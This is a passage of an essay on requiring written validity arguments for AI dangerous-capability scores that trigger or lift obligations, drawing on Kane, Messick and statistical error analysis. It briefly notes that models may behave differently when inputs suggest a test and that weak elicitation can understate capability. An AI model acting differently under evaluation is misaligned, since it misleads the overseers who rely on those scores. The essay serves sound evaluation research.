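# Requiring validity arguments for AI scores that trigger obligations

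## Scores that trigger obligations, and what makes a score valid

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most test results only inform engineers and customers, but a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy can require the developer to add safeguards, report to an authority or hold back a release because of a result. A result can also exempt the developer from such requirements. Educational and psychological testers have argued for about a century over when a score can justify a consequential decision, and one proposal for AI adopts their answer that anyone who makes a decision depend on a score should have to explain in writing why the score can support it.

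On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Critical is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

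In response to this conclusion, OpenAI immediately paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began restricting network access and isolating test environments, and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The announcement describes performance "strong enough" to prevent the company from ruling out the capability, but it gives no score and does not name the tests or the result that would have been low enough to rule it out.

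### Three ways a score can bind a developer

A *decision-triggering score* is a test result that imposes or lifts an obligation under a rule or company policy. The result may be a percentage, a count of completed tasks or a grade from a panel of experts. These scores bind developers in different ways, and the kinds of mistakes that should worry an outsider also differ.

Some scores impose duties directly, as in China's national standard for generative AI services, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which covers 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert state power to the disclosure of trade secrets. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all these risks. On separate question sets, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more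 than 5% of those it should answer. A model that misses any of these thresholds is "non-compliant", and its provider has to improve it to meet the standard. The standard is classed as recommended, so a failing score is not in itself a breach of law, but the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services. Its translators at Georgetown University question how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so fast.

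Other scores remove obligations. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may skip outside evaluation of a new model if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on a set of lightweight benchmarks. A low score therefore saves the developer time and money, whereas developers usually benefit from high scores. The danger is that a developer may do a poor job of *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A developer that prompts the model carelessly, or gives it too few tools or too little computing time, gets a lower score and a lighter burden, even if it intended neither.

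Other scores inform a judgement about a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which a policy requires stronger measures. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it sets a lower "alert threshold" on its tests as an early warning. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. OpenAI's experts made a cautious judgement about Astra. Both companies may have been right, since the models and the policies differ. But in both cases people had to interpret the results, and readers would learn little from a published score about how they did so.

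### What stands between a number and a decision

Cyber capability is a *construct*, an ability or property that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which testers can measure directly. For example, accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct that testers can measure only through indicators. The number of planted flaws that a model exploits in a laboratory is likewise a criterion, but OpenAI's Critical level concerns what the model could do to real, defended systems.

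The *cut score* is the value at which a decision changes. In the Chinese test of generated content, it is 90%. How much weight to give a result near the cut score depends partly on *reliability*, which is how consistently the score would repeat with another run, sample of questions, grader or laboratory.

A model that should fail can pass by chance. Suppose a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, just under the bar. If the 1,000 questions are treated as independent draws, the standard error of the score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, and the model will pass a single check about one time in six. The refusal test can use as few as 300 questions of each kind. At that size, a model whose true refusal rate is 94% on requests it should refuse would clear the 95% bar more than a quarter of the time. If the first test had 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the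 89% model would pass it less than one time in a thousand.

Adding more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong questions. A score also needs *validity*, the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of it. The Chinese standard also suggests that providers build a bank of safety questions, use it to optimise the model, and then test again. If that bank overlaps with the one in the formal assessment, a pass rate of 97% might mean that the model has become safer, or that it has learned these questions. The score would be highly repeatable in either case. Reliability is therefore almost always necessary for a sound decision about a single model, but it is not sufficient.

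### Why a test is not valid in itself

Most measurement specialists think a benchmark can be judged valid only for a particular claim based on its scores. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems. This is reasonable support for the claim that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, because the techniques overlap. But it gives almost no support to the claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. On their account, human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking, and the contest reveals little about these.

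Four of the same researchers turned this into advice for lawmakers. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that companies often cite as evidence of general reasoning. The brief objects to what people conclude from GPQA scores but finds little fault with the test itself.

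How a score is used matters as much as the claim made from it. To rank models, a benchmark only has to score the better ones above the worse ones. There is decent evidence that benchmarks can do this. Salaudeen and colleagues note that training methods that raise scores across several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks. A duty triggered at a cut score requires more, because the score itself has to be meaningful, not only the order of the models.

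Suppose three models score 40, 55 and 70 on a test of hacking skill, and a rule requires extra security for any model that scores above 60. The rule applies only to the strongest model. A second team then gives all three models better tools, and they score 55, 70 and 85. The ranking is the same, so a buyer choosing between the models could have relied on the first scores, but the rule now applies to the middle model too. Even the second set of scores shows which models need extra security only if someone can explain why a score of 60 on this test marks a level of skill that calls for it.

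Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of which models pose systemic risk, and that developers of those models have heavier obligations. If the benchmarks don't track that risk, the classification will look precise but won't protect anyone.

Rewording a threshold can disrupt the link between a test and the decision based on it, even if the test doesn't change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rewrote it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic holds that its models may give significant uplift to people trying to make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons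 for the change. But a study of how much a model helps novices is direct evidence about whether it meets the old threshold and only indirect evidence about the new one, because helping someone is different from substituting for an expert. Using the study's scores to apply the new threshold therefore requires a new validity argument.

Whoever proposes a use for a benchmark must therefore provide evidence that its scores are valid for that use. Academics who build a benchmark to compare research methods must show that it compares them well. If a company or regulator later uses the benchmark to trigger obligations, it must provide new evidence for that use.

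### From predicting outcomes to justifying actions

Through the first half of the twentieth century, testers typically asked whether a test measured what its makers claimed, and they usually took a correlation as proof. They considered a test valid for whatever it predicted. This works tolerably well when there is a trustworthy outcome to predict, such as later grades or job performance. It helps little with anxiety or intelligence, for which there is no such outcome.

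Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed that difficulty in a 1955 paper. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the paper's central rule, that construct validation applies whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition, meaning it cannot be measured directly. With no established measure to check scores against, the tester has to set out a theory of the quality, work out how scores ought to behave if the theory is right, and see whether they do. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, ought to rise before an examination. Dangerous AI capabilities present much the same problem, since no responsible developer will test a model on a working power grid to find out whether its scores were right.

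For some time afterwards, testers treated validity as a set of types and matched each type to a kind of test. School achievement tests were checked for "content validity", meaning that the questions covered the subject, while tests for other purposes were checked with predictive correlations. Shepard (2016), an education researcher at the University of Colorado, counts the rejection of this scheme among the major reforms that began in the 1970s. The scheme was inadequate because a tester who may choose a single type of evidence can choose the most convenient one, and a test that covers its subject perfectly may still be a bad way to decide who gets promoted.

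Ideas about validity changed fastest in the 1980s. Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* traces the change from Cronbach's 1980 paper, "Validity on Parole", to a 1989 chapter by Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service. Messick combined the types of validity into one broader concept. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations and the actions that people base on scores. For a score that triggers a duty, "actions" is the most important word in this definition. On Messick's account, someone must show both that a test measures hacking skill and that pausing development, or declining to pause it, is an appropriate response to the result.

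The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, adopted the unified view of validity. The 1999 edition dropped the division into content, criterion and construct validity. The current edition, from 2014, defines validity by how well theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for an intended purpose. Shepard reads this definition as treating interpretation and use as a single idea, so nobody can settle what a score means before considering its purpose. The three organizations are now revising the *Standards* and named a committee for the revision in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

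Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts the definition. Denny Borsboom and others argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. That would make validity a property of the test itself. A related complaint is that the official definition uses one word for two questions, whether a score means what people take it to mean and whether acting on it is justified. The complaint has some force, because a perfectly accurate measure of hacking skill could still trigger a pointless duty. For a regulator, though, the choice of term matters little, because anyone who lets a score impose an obligation needs to answer both questions.

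Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they set out to measure, or no definition at all. Slightly under half had no reported construct validation, either as a written rationale or as data. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless. That seems too strong, since a benchmark with no written rationale may still rank models well. But without a rationale or data, an outsider can't tell whether it does, and that matters much more once a score can stop a release or excuse a developer from scrutiny.

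Under the proposal, every score that triggers a decision should come with a written argument linking the test to the capability it is supposed to measure, and that capability to the decision. The argument would follow the approach that the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed for educational tests. People other than its author should be able to review and try to rebut it. Whether this is worth requiring depends on whether anyone can make such arguments well for abilities that nobody can safely observe in action, and on whether developers and regulators decide differently once they have to make them.

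## The argument from test performance to decision

Michael Kane started from the complaint that testers had plenty of advice on how to run a validity study but very little on which study to run. The 1985 edition of the *Standards* had 25 entries on validity, and Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, counted 16 that dealt with collecting or reporting a single kind of evidence, correlations with an outcome. A tester with no way of choosing will tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

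Kane's remedy was to write down every step of the reasoning from the score to the decision before collecting evidence, and then to collect evidence on the most doubtful steps.

### Stating the reasoning and testing it

The *interpretation/use argument* is the chain of reasoning from test performance to a decision, including the assumptions behind each step. The *validity argument* evaluates that chain, using the evidence for and against each step. Kane originally called the chain an "interpretive argument". *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) uses the newer name, which makes it clear that the chain covers how people use a score as well as how they interpret it. In general usage, "validity argument" often means both the chain and its evaluation.

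Kane's example was an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in calculus if they reach the cut score and in remedial algebra if they don't. The obvious reasoning is that calculus requires algebra, the test measures the algebra that calculus requires, and the cut score is in the right place. Kane found that the decision also depends on assumptions that usually go unstated. The remedial course must help weak students, and students who pass the test must have little to gain from taking it. Sorting students must also be better than redesigning the calculus course so that everyone can cope. Even a flawless algebra test would not make these assumptions true. Kane expected most flaws to lie in assumptions like these, because errors of logic are easier to find and fix.

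When a score triggers an obligation, it is useful to treat the chain of reasoning and its evaluation as two arguments, because a developer can write the chain and someone else can test it. Newton (2013), in *Two Kinds of Argument?*, concluded instead that there is only one, the validity argument, and it is true that nobody can evaluate a chain of reasoning without restating it.

### Four steps from responses to action

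Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, lists four main inferences in Kane's account: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme is a convenient way to lay out each one. In his well-known example from *The Uses of Argument*, someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Harry's birthplace is the *data*, and his being a British subject is the *claim*. The *warrant* is the general rule that licenses the step from data to claim: a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. The nationality statutes are the *backing*, which supports the rule if someone doubts it. A *rebuttal*, or defeater, is a circumstance in which the rule would not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners. Since there may be such circumstances, the careful conclusion is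 that Harry is "presumably" British.

Suppose that a developer tests a new model on 50 practice computer networks, built to resemble those of small companies. On each network, the model has to break in without human help and copy a particular file. It succeeds on 32, a score of 64%. The developer's policy is about models that can break into a typical small company's network unaided. Under that policy, the developer may release a model that scores 60% or more only to vetted customers.

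**Scoring** is the inference from the model's responses to the score. The data are the records of 50 attempts, and the claim is that 64% is the correct score for them. The warrant is that the grading program counts an attempt as a success when, and only when, the model broke in and copied the file. Security experts could provide backing by grading a sample of the records by hand. A rebuttal would be that some of the files could be read without breaking in.

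This step is harder when another AI model does the grading. In a small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026), a language model graded 54 outputs on tasks with ambiguous or conflicting instructions. It agreed with Reynolds's own labels on 67% to 98% of the outputs, depending on the kind of label, but on none of the outputs that Reynolds had labelled as risky or as partial successes. High overall agreement is therefore poor backing for the grades if the rare cases matter most.

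**Generalisation** leads from this score to the model's expected score across all practice networks of the same kind. People often take this step without noticing. Kane observes that we say "John got a 60" and leave out the date, the room and the marker, as if none of them mattered. The data are the 64%, and the claim is that the model would score about 64% on other such networks. The warrant is that the 50 networks are a large enough and representative sample, and that the occasion and the grader made no real difference. Backing would come from new runs on new networks. One rebuttal is that some of these networks were in the model's training data. Another is that the sample is too small, since the standard error is about seven points and the cut score is only four points away.

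**Extrapolation** goes from performance on the test to performance outside it. The data are the expected score on practice networks, and the claim is that the model can break into the networks of real small companies. This needs a warrant that real networks require similar skills to the practice ones. The developer might back it with records of real break-ins, or with evidence that human professionals who do well on the practice networks also succeed when companies hire them to attack real ones. A rebuttal might be that real companies have staff who notice intruders. Kane concedes that there is no sharp line between generalisation and extrapolation, because testers rarely draw a random sample of the tasks they care about.

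**Decision** leads from the ability to the action. The model's ability is now the data, and the claim is that the developer should release the model only to vetted customers. The warrant is that restricting a model with this ability prevents enough harm to justify the drawbacks, including the loss to small companies that would have used the model to find their own weaknesses. Part of the backing is factual, such as evidence that vetting keeps attackers out, and part is a judgement about how much weight to give each outcome. A strong rebuttal would be that anyone can already download an equally capable model. As with the remedial course in Kane's example, the decision makes little sense if vetting doesn't work.

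The number of steps can vary. Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, describe a six-step argument for TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants. The added steps include one to establish that the test tasks call on the abilities that matter at university, and another to attribute performance to those abilities and not to something else.

### Weak steps and ambitious claims

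Each step takes the previous step's claim as its data, so evidence for a later step can't fix a flaw in an earlier one. Burstein and LaFlair note that if an automated grader is biased, the argument deteriorates however good the rest of the evidence is. Kane compares the argument to a bridge with several spans. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use the same comparison in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* and conclude that researchers should look for the weakest span first.

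Suppose a reviewer gives the scoring step a 95% chance of being sound, and gives generalisation, extrapolation and decision chances of 90%, 50% and 90%, each assuming the earlier steps are sound. The chance that the whole chain is sound is the product, about 38%. Perfecting the grader would raise this to only about 41%, while evidence that raised extrapolation from 50% to 80% would bring it to about 62%. These numbers are made up, and nobody could assign real ones with much precision. Still, developers can easily spend their effort on the wrong step, because scoring and generalisation are the steps they can study in the laboratory.

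If a step in the argument fails, the developer can't cite the score as a reason to restrict the model. The decision may still be right, because the developer may have other good reasons for it.

More ambitious claims need more evidence because they need more steps, or stronger warrants for the same steps. The developer needs only scoring and generalisation to claim that the model would score about 64% on similar practice networks. A claim about real small companies also needs extrapolation. A claim about banks or power grids would need a much stronger warrant, since their defences differ more from anything in the test. The developer can always make a narrower claim that its evidence supports, but the policy may require an answer to the broader question.

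### From school tests to machine-learning benchmarks

Freiesleben and Zezulka, both philosophers of science, adapt Kane's account to machine learning benchmarks. They write the basic idea as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is some further assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. The scores almost never imply the conclusion on their own, so researchers have to find out what A contains and whether it is true. They should define the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They will usually have to repeat these steps.

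Machine learning already has a good theory of generalisation. A model's error on a benchmark of n items is the average (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. This average is a good estimate of the expected error on new items from the same source, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], if the test items had no influence on the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this theory covers only items from the same source. They also split Kane's extrapolation into a step from this benchmark to other benchmarks, which researchers can check by experiment, and a step from benchmarks to the task in general, which rests mostly on argument about what the task involves.

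Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard measure of progress in computer vision. Between 2010 and 2015 the best error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same. Roughly a fifth of the original images also had more than one plausible label. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence about which models are better at classifying images, but much weaker evidence about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. This is a problem for attaching an obligation to a fixed score, because a cut score depends on that second claim about error rates, which failed even for one of the most closely studied benchmarks in the field.

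They treat decision rules separately, using three conditions from Kane. The rule has to reflect the costs and benefits of acting, be fair across the groups it affects, and not have bad effects on the wider system compared with other possible rules. A familiar example of such an effect is standardised tests changing what schools teach. In AI, a rule might lead developers to train their models for the test or to stop looking hard for dangerous abilities. A rule can fail these conditions even if the score is perfectly accurate. Kane also insists that the interpretation of a score may still be sound if a use of it turns out to be unacceptable.

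### Showing that a model lacks an ability

Suppose the model had broken into only 10 of the 50 networks, and the developer wanted to conclude that it can't break into the networks of small companies. The earlier argument doesn't work in reverse, because a success shows that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions, whereas a failure has many possible causes. Reynolds lists several that look identical in a pass/fail record, including a lack of ability, a refusal on safety grounds, a broken tool and a fault in the scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent). The model might also have succeeded with more time or a better prompt.

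The argument for absence therefore needs an extra warrant, that the testers elicited close to the best performance anyone with access to the model could get. The testers could back this warrant by reading the records of failed attempts, checking whether the score still rises with more computing time, and asking another team to try. A much higher score later obtained by any team from the same model would be a rebuttal.

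Some threats to validity undermine only high scores or only low ones. If the model saw the practice networks in training, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill, but a low score is stronger evidence of inability because the model failed despite having seen them.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's second case shows how much evidence a claim of absence can require. In 2017, researchers invited teams to predict how the lives of teenagers had turned out, using data from a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 American families. The teams submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. To conclude from these scores that such outcomes are unpredictable, one would have to show that the models came close to the best possible predictor and that the low scores weren't due to missing information.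 The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which left little data for learning which of them mattered. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found influences that the survey had missed, such as a strong network of support outside one child's immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor.

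A developer could narrow its claim in the same way, to say that its own team, with certain tools and a certain amount of effort, did not get the model to break into more than 10 networks. That claim may well be true, but whether it should be enough to lift an obligation is a question for the decision step.

The choice of tasks also affects what a score can show. In Kane's placement test, a student who lacks algebra will probably struggle with calculus, but a student who knows algebra may still fail for some other reason. Similarly, if a model fails a test of one skill that every attack requires, even after thorough elicitation, that is good evidence that it can't carry out the whole attack, but passing doesn't show that it can. Complete tasks at least as hard as the real ones are a better way to show that a model has the ability.

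### Can the proponent choose an easy argument?

Whoever writes the interpretation/use argument chooses what it claims, and may choose a claim that is easy to defend. The developer in the example could claim only that its model scores 20% on practice networks, support this with a hundred repeat runs, and then release the model as though the result showed something about real companies. Messick raised a related concern in the 1980s, when he criticised the *Standards* for letting testers rely on one limited kind of evidence.

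Kane holds that the argument must extend to the decision, because validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it. A modest claim about practice networks therefore can't justify an unrestricted release. The evidence should also address the most doubtful parts of the argument. Kane describes an early stage in which test developers build a plausible case, and a later one in which the case must survive serious attempts to refute it with data. He likens the two stages to conjecture and refutation in Karl Popper's account of science. Shepard thinks the approach makes validation more practical because it identifies the claims that most need investigation, including claims about unintended consequences.

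These replies explain what a good argument contains, but they don't give anyone a reason to write one. A developer that sets its own policy can still word it to suit its evidence. It has less freedom when a law or an outside standard fixes both the ability to be measured and the action that follows. It could still choose weak warrants for the steps from test performance to that action, and someone else would have to notice.

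### Does validity mean only that a test measures something real?

Borsboom objects more fundamentally that validity, on his causal definition, depends only on whether a real attribute produces the differences in scores, and not on any decision. Borsboom (2006) urged psychologists to begin by modelling how an attribute produces test results. He called construct validity a black hole, and remarked that no physicists are still trying to work out whether metre sticks really measure length.

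In a reply published alongside Borsboom's essay, Kane accepted causal claims, provided that someone justifies them, but saw them as one kind of interpretation among several. He also thought Borsboom had the order of work wrong. Researchers can explain how an attribute produces scores only once they have a good theory of the attribute, and this tends to come near the end of a research programme. Length, for example, was once defined by a metal bar in Paris, which worked well enough until physicists needed something better. Kane objected to slipping theoretical claims in "under the radar" by fitting a statistical model to some answers, calling the result "intelligence", and assuming that it will predict behaviour elsewhere.

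The warning applies to hacking ability too, since no established theory explains how such an ability produces a model's scores. Borsboom's question is still worth asking the developer in the example. If the score rises from 64% to 80% because someone repaired a faulty tool, the increase did not come from a change in the model. But even a full answer would not show that the developer should restrict the release, so a score that triggers an obligation also needs the rest of Kane's chain.

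Borsboom and Keith Markus make a sharper objection in *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013). Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and they had ways to measure it. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, their measurements seem to have been valid, although phlogiston does not exist. The objection is right that a well-supported interpretation can be false. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as complementary, because Borsboom's is about what makes a measurement valid and Kane's is about how to find out whether it is. Regulators can work only with the evidence they have, so they need something like Kane's account. The phlogiston case is a good reason for them to let people reopen arguments that regulators have already accepted.

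## Evidence that the score measures the named capability

Many published AI scores come with little evidence for scoring and generalisation, the first two steps in Kane's chain. This matters most when a result is close to the cut score, because a small error there can change what the developer has to do.

### A score of 62% and a cut score of 60%

Suppose a rule imposes a duty at a score of 60%, and a model scores 62% by getting 124 of 200 test items right. If the items are independent draws from a much larger pool, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 points. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 55% to 69%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers to report the standard error beside every score.

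Test items often come in groups, such as five questions about the same computer program. A model that handles the program well will tend to get all five right, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first. The statistician Leslie Kish's *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, measures this loss as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so the 200 items carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.2, to about 5.1 points, and the interval widens to about 52% to 72%.

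Allowing for groups can increase the standard error more in real tests than in the example, where it makes the error about 1.48 times as large. Miller calculated standard errors with and without this correction for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The corrected error was 1.10 times as large on one reading test, 3.05 times as large on another, and 1.88 times as large on a set of school maths problems translated into several languages. The example also has only 40 groups, while *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum for the standard correction. With fewer groups, the corrected error tends to be too small, so even 52% to 72% may be a little narrow.

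The result then supports the claim that the model would probably score between 52% and 72% on other items of this kind, but not a claim that its true rate is above or below 60%. For someone with no prior view of the true rate, the chance that it exceeds 60% is only about 64%. To lift the whole interval above 60% at the same score, the testers would need about 2,300 independent items, or about 5,000 in groups of five. If the rule refers only to the observed score, the duty applies anyway, and whether that is sensible depends on whether wrongly imposing the duty does more harm than wrongly withholding it.

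Running the same items again reduces only part of the variance in a score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on these exact items) from generalized accuracy (the target of Kane's generalisation step). Miller writes the variance of the average score over n items as (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where Var(x) is how much the model's chance of success varies between items and E[σ²] is how much its results vary, on average, between runs of the same item. Running every item K times divides only the second term by K. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. A very narrow interval from repeat runs alone therefore describes only benchmark accuracy.

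The usual formula also fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 items for which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is minor for a score of 124 out of 200 but serious when a model fails all 20 tasks on a difficult test, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's inability were certain. In that case the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, includes success rates up to about 16%. A developer trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability should use an interval like this.

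### How hard the testers tried

No confidence interval accounts for weak elicitation, which lowers the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A fixed budget runs out first on long tasks, which are often the ones regulators care about most. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget passed 10 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% as the budget increased from one million to 10 million tokens.

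Testers can best answer this threat by reporting scores at several budgets and recording the prompts and tools they tried. If the score levels off as the budget grows, more effort of the same kind probably won't raise it much, although a better method still might. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it should be described in the validity argument as a lower bound.

Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result, because they may find prompts that suit those questions and little else. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. As a starting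 point, the document suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

On a 200-item test, that leaves 40 to 60 items for the score. With 50 items, a result of 62% has a standard error of about 6.9 points and an interval from about 49% to 75%, before any allowance for groups. The precaution against tuning therefore doubles the sampling error compared with scoring all 200 items. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Testers who expect a result near a cut score would do better to tune on a separate set of similar items and keep all 200 for the final score.

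### Leaked items, wrong keys and lenient graders

Errors in a test can shift a model's score without widening its confidence interval. A model with a true success rate of 58% can easily score 62%. This happens if 20 of the 200 items leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right and 58% of the others. It also happens if the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten. Errors in the answer key usually lower the score instead. If the key is wrong on ten items, a model that really gets 65% right will score about 62%.

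To check for leaks, testers can write new items by the same method and see whether the score falls. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, dropped significantly on new questions of the same kind. It warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, partly because researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark. Secret items are a stronger protection, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US standards agency announced in July 2026 that it would test models on datasets that their developers cannot see.

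The obvious way to check for wrong answer keys is to have experts solve a sample of items without seeing the official answers. Tests of AI agents need a further check, because the task itself may be broken. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Any argument about an agent's score could include a trial run with a do-nothing agent, which requires very few resources.

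Testers can check a grader by having people grade a sample of the same answers, but raw agreement may make the grader look more reliable than it is. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. If two graders with those pass rates agree on 90% of answers, the figure corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or compliance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. The papers were chosen to cover known kinds of failure, so that share is not an estimate for the whole field. Near a cut score, both the number and the direction of a grader's mistakes matter, but an agreement figure doesn't show the direction.

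Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, which can raise or lower the score. Testers can look for this by comparing runs with and without such cues.

### What the items stand for

If a hacking test consists mostly of website flaws, its score measures skill at attacking websites. That score may be too high or too low for hacking in general, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths competition that uses easy numbers because it bans calculators. A good score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The evidence that answers this threat to validity is a description of the full range of tasks the capability covers and an account of how the testers drew their items from that range.

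Benchmark makers often provide neither. Branford and Kraft relied on the review by Bean and colleagues for their complaint about contested definitions. Bean's team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. After reading those, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

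Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks, 17.1% used random sampling at least partly to choose items, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. About a third of the papers compared models with a human baseline.

The figure of 53.4% overstates how many benchmarks could support an obligation, since a paper could count towards it by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly noisy. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, below even the 0.67 that Caban suggests for exploratory work. The review covers conference papers, so it misses many of the private tests companies use for their own capability thresholds.

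### Looking for a capability in a table of scores

If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. Kearns (2025) turned this idea into a statistical method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Psychologists often use a factor model, x = Lf + e, where x is the list of scores, f is a smaller list of hidden abilities, L gives how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each test.

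Larger language models do better at almost everything, so what looks like a general ability may just be an effect of size. Kearns therefore let each ability depend on the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), with room for error. Kearns also rescaled the scores so that performance could rise along an S-shaped curve, starting at the rate expected from guessing. The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

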